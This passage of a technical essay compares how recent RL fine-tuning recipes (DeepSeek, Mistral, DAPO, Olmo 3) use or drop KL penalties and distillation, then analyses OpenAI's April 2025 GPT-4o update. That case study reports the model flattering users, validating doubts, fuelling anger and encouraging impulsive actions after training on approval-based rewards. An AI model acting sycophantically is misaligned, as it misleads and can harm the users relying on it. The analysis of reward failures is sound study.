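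Among the recipes with clear KL settings, only the stages that train on preferences use a fixed reference model. These are InstructGPT's PPO stage and Olmo 3's DPO stage. None of the reinforcement learning runs for reasoning kept the policy near a fixed starting point. This agrees with the experiments, in which verifiers had fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. Even in DPO, the reference model was not enough protection, since Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important for good results.

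DeepSeek also changed how it calculates the penalty. For R1, it put the estimate $K_3$ in the loss, where Shah and colleagues showed that its gradient differs from that of the reverse-KL penalty. For V3.2, DeepSeek multiplied $K_3$ by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. In the earlier example with two tokens, $K_3$ gave a gradient of −0.20 in the reward and 0.40 in the loss. Differentiating the product adds these two gradients, which gives the correct value of 0.20. The term "a KL penalty" therefore refers to different restraints in reports from before and after this change.

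Developers have also found other ways to do what the KL penalty does. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's PPO stage because scores on standard language tests had fallen despite the penalty. DAPO's looser clipping was meant to keep responses varied. Under the tighter limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012, which makes it hard for a rare but useful step to become common. Mistral reports that training on text alone, without a KL penalty, maintained or improved its model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget little when they learn from their own samples.

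### Changes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 keeps GRPO but no longer uses it to produce the final model. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, by supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then trains a single student $\pi_\theta$ to imitate them by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This is on-policy distillation, the method that can move a prompt into a model's weights, with specialists in place of a prompted teacher. KL divergence is now the whole objective instead of a penalty on it.

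One way to minimise this sum is a policy gradient whose reward is the log-ratio between teacher and student on each sampled token. DeepSeek considered that too noisy and instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which takes more computation but gives a steadier gradient. The last stage therefore has no reward and no policy gradient, but it still needs fresh samples from the student. That supports the earlier conclusion that fresh samples are harder to replace than the reward model. DeepSeek still uses policy gradients at an earlier stage, to train the specialists.

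DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks without a verifier, the model being trained judges responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Because the judge and the policy share weights, the judge may miss the policy's mistakes, so people still have to check some of the results.

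Prompts are also part of these recipes. The most thorough of V4's three reasoning modes has its own reinforcement learning settings and a system prompt that tells the model to test its logic against every possible case. Mistral found that training was sensitive to the system prompt. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" made its responses more varied and improved exploration.

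### How much a recipe can prove

The five later recipes match the experimental results most clearly on the critic. None of them uses one, and their models perform well, so a critic is not necessary for training strong language models. The recipes also support mixing sources of reward, and some preferences need no reward model. Mistral gives 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format and another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. In a test on a smaller model, DeepSeek found that a similar language reward slightly lowered coding scores, but kept it because people found the output easier to read.

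But these recipes are not independent evidence, since several teams may have made the same choice because one of them made it first. DeepSeek's researchers invented GRPO, and the other teams built on it. *Magistral* and Ettinger and colleagues both cite DAPO when explaining their changes to GRPO, including the removal of the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call this removal common practice and cite GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as another example.

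Developers also choose what to publish, and Mistral is unusual in describing experiments that failed. *DAPO* says that OpenAI and DeepSeek withheld important details of how they trained their reasoning models. Its initial GRPO run, on the same Qwen model that DeepSeek had used, scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek reported. A table of optimisers and penalties can therefore miss choices that matter more than either. Outsiders usually can't fill in such a table at all for the strongest closed models.

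### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's most detailed public account of a training failure, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

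OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, the company said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

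The target formula shows how a modest change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a candid response and a flattering one. The candid response scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user approval, and the flattering response scores the reverse. At $\beta = 0.2$, the target gives the flattering response 5% of the time if user approval makes up 20% of the total reward, 27% of the time at 40%, and 73% of the time at 60%. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

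Users had not rated the responses that the model wrote during training, so the new reward probably came from a network that predicted their ratings. If so, the failure could have been ordinary overoptimisation, in which the policy learned to write responses that the network rated higher than users would. But users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so the reward may have predicted approval quite accurately. Approval was the wrong thing to maximise, and neither a more accurate reward model nor a better optimiser would fix that problem.

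OpenAI's tests could not easily distinguish approval from quality either. Its trials with small groups of users measured thumbs up and down, preferences between responses and patterns of use, so they relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the new reward. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their impression was the closest thing OpenAI had to a measure of quality independent of the reward, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

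Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says such feedback is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, since disapproval may reveal errors even if approval rewards flattery. OpenAI has not reported testing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data separately.

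OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt is a useful emergency measure because it doesn't require replacing or retraining the model. But OpenAI still rolled the model back, and it planned to change both the training and the system prompts in the longer term. A model may also fail to follow an instruction to be candid if the user's messages ask for agreement.

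OpenAI published no figures on how sycophantic the model was before and after the prompt change, and it restored the old model too soon for outsiders to measure the difference. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. Its two accounts describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, but name no optimiser and don't mention a KL penalty. The case therefore can't show whether a stronger penalty or a shorter training run would have prevented the failure.
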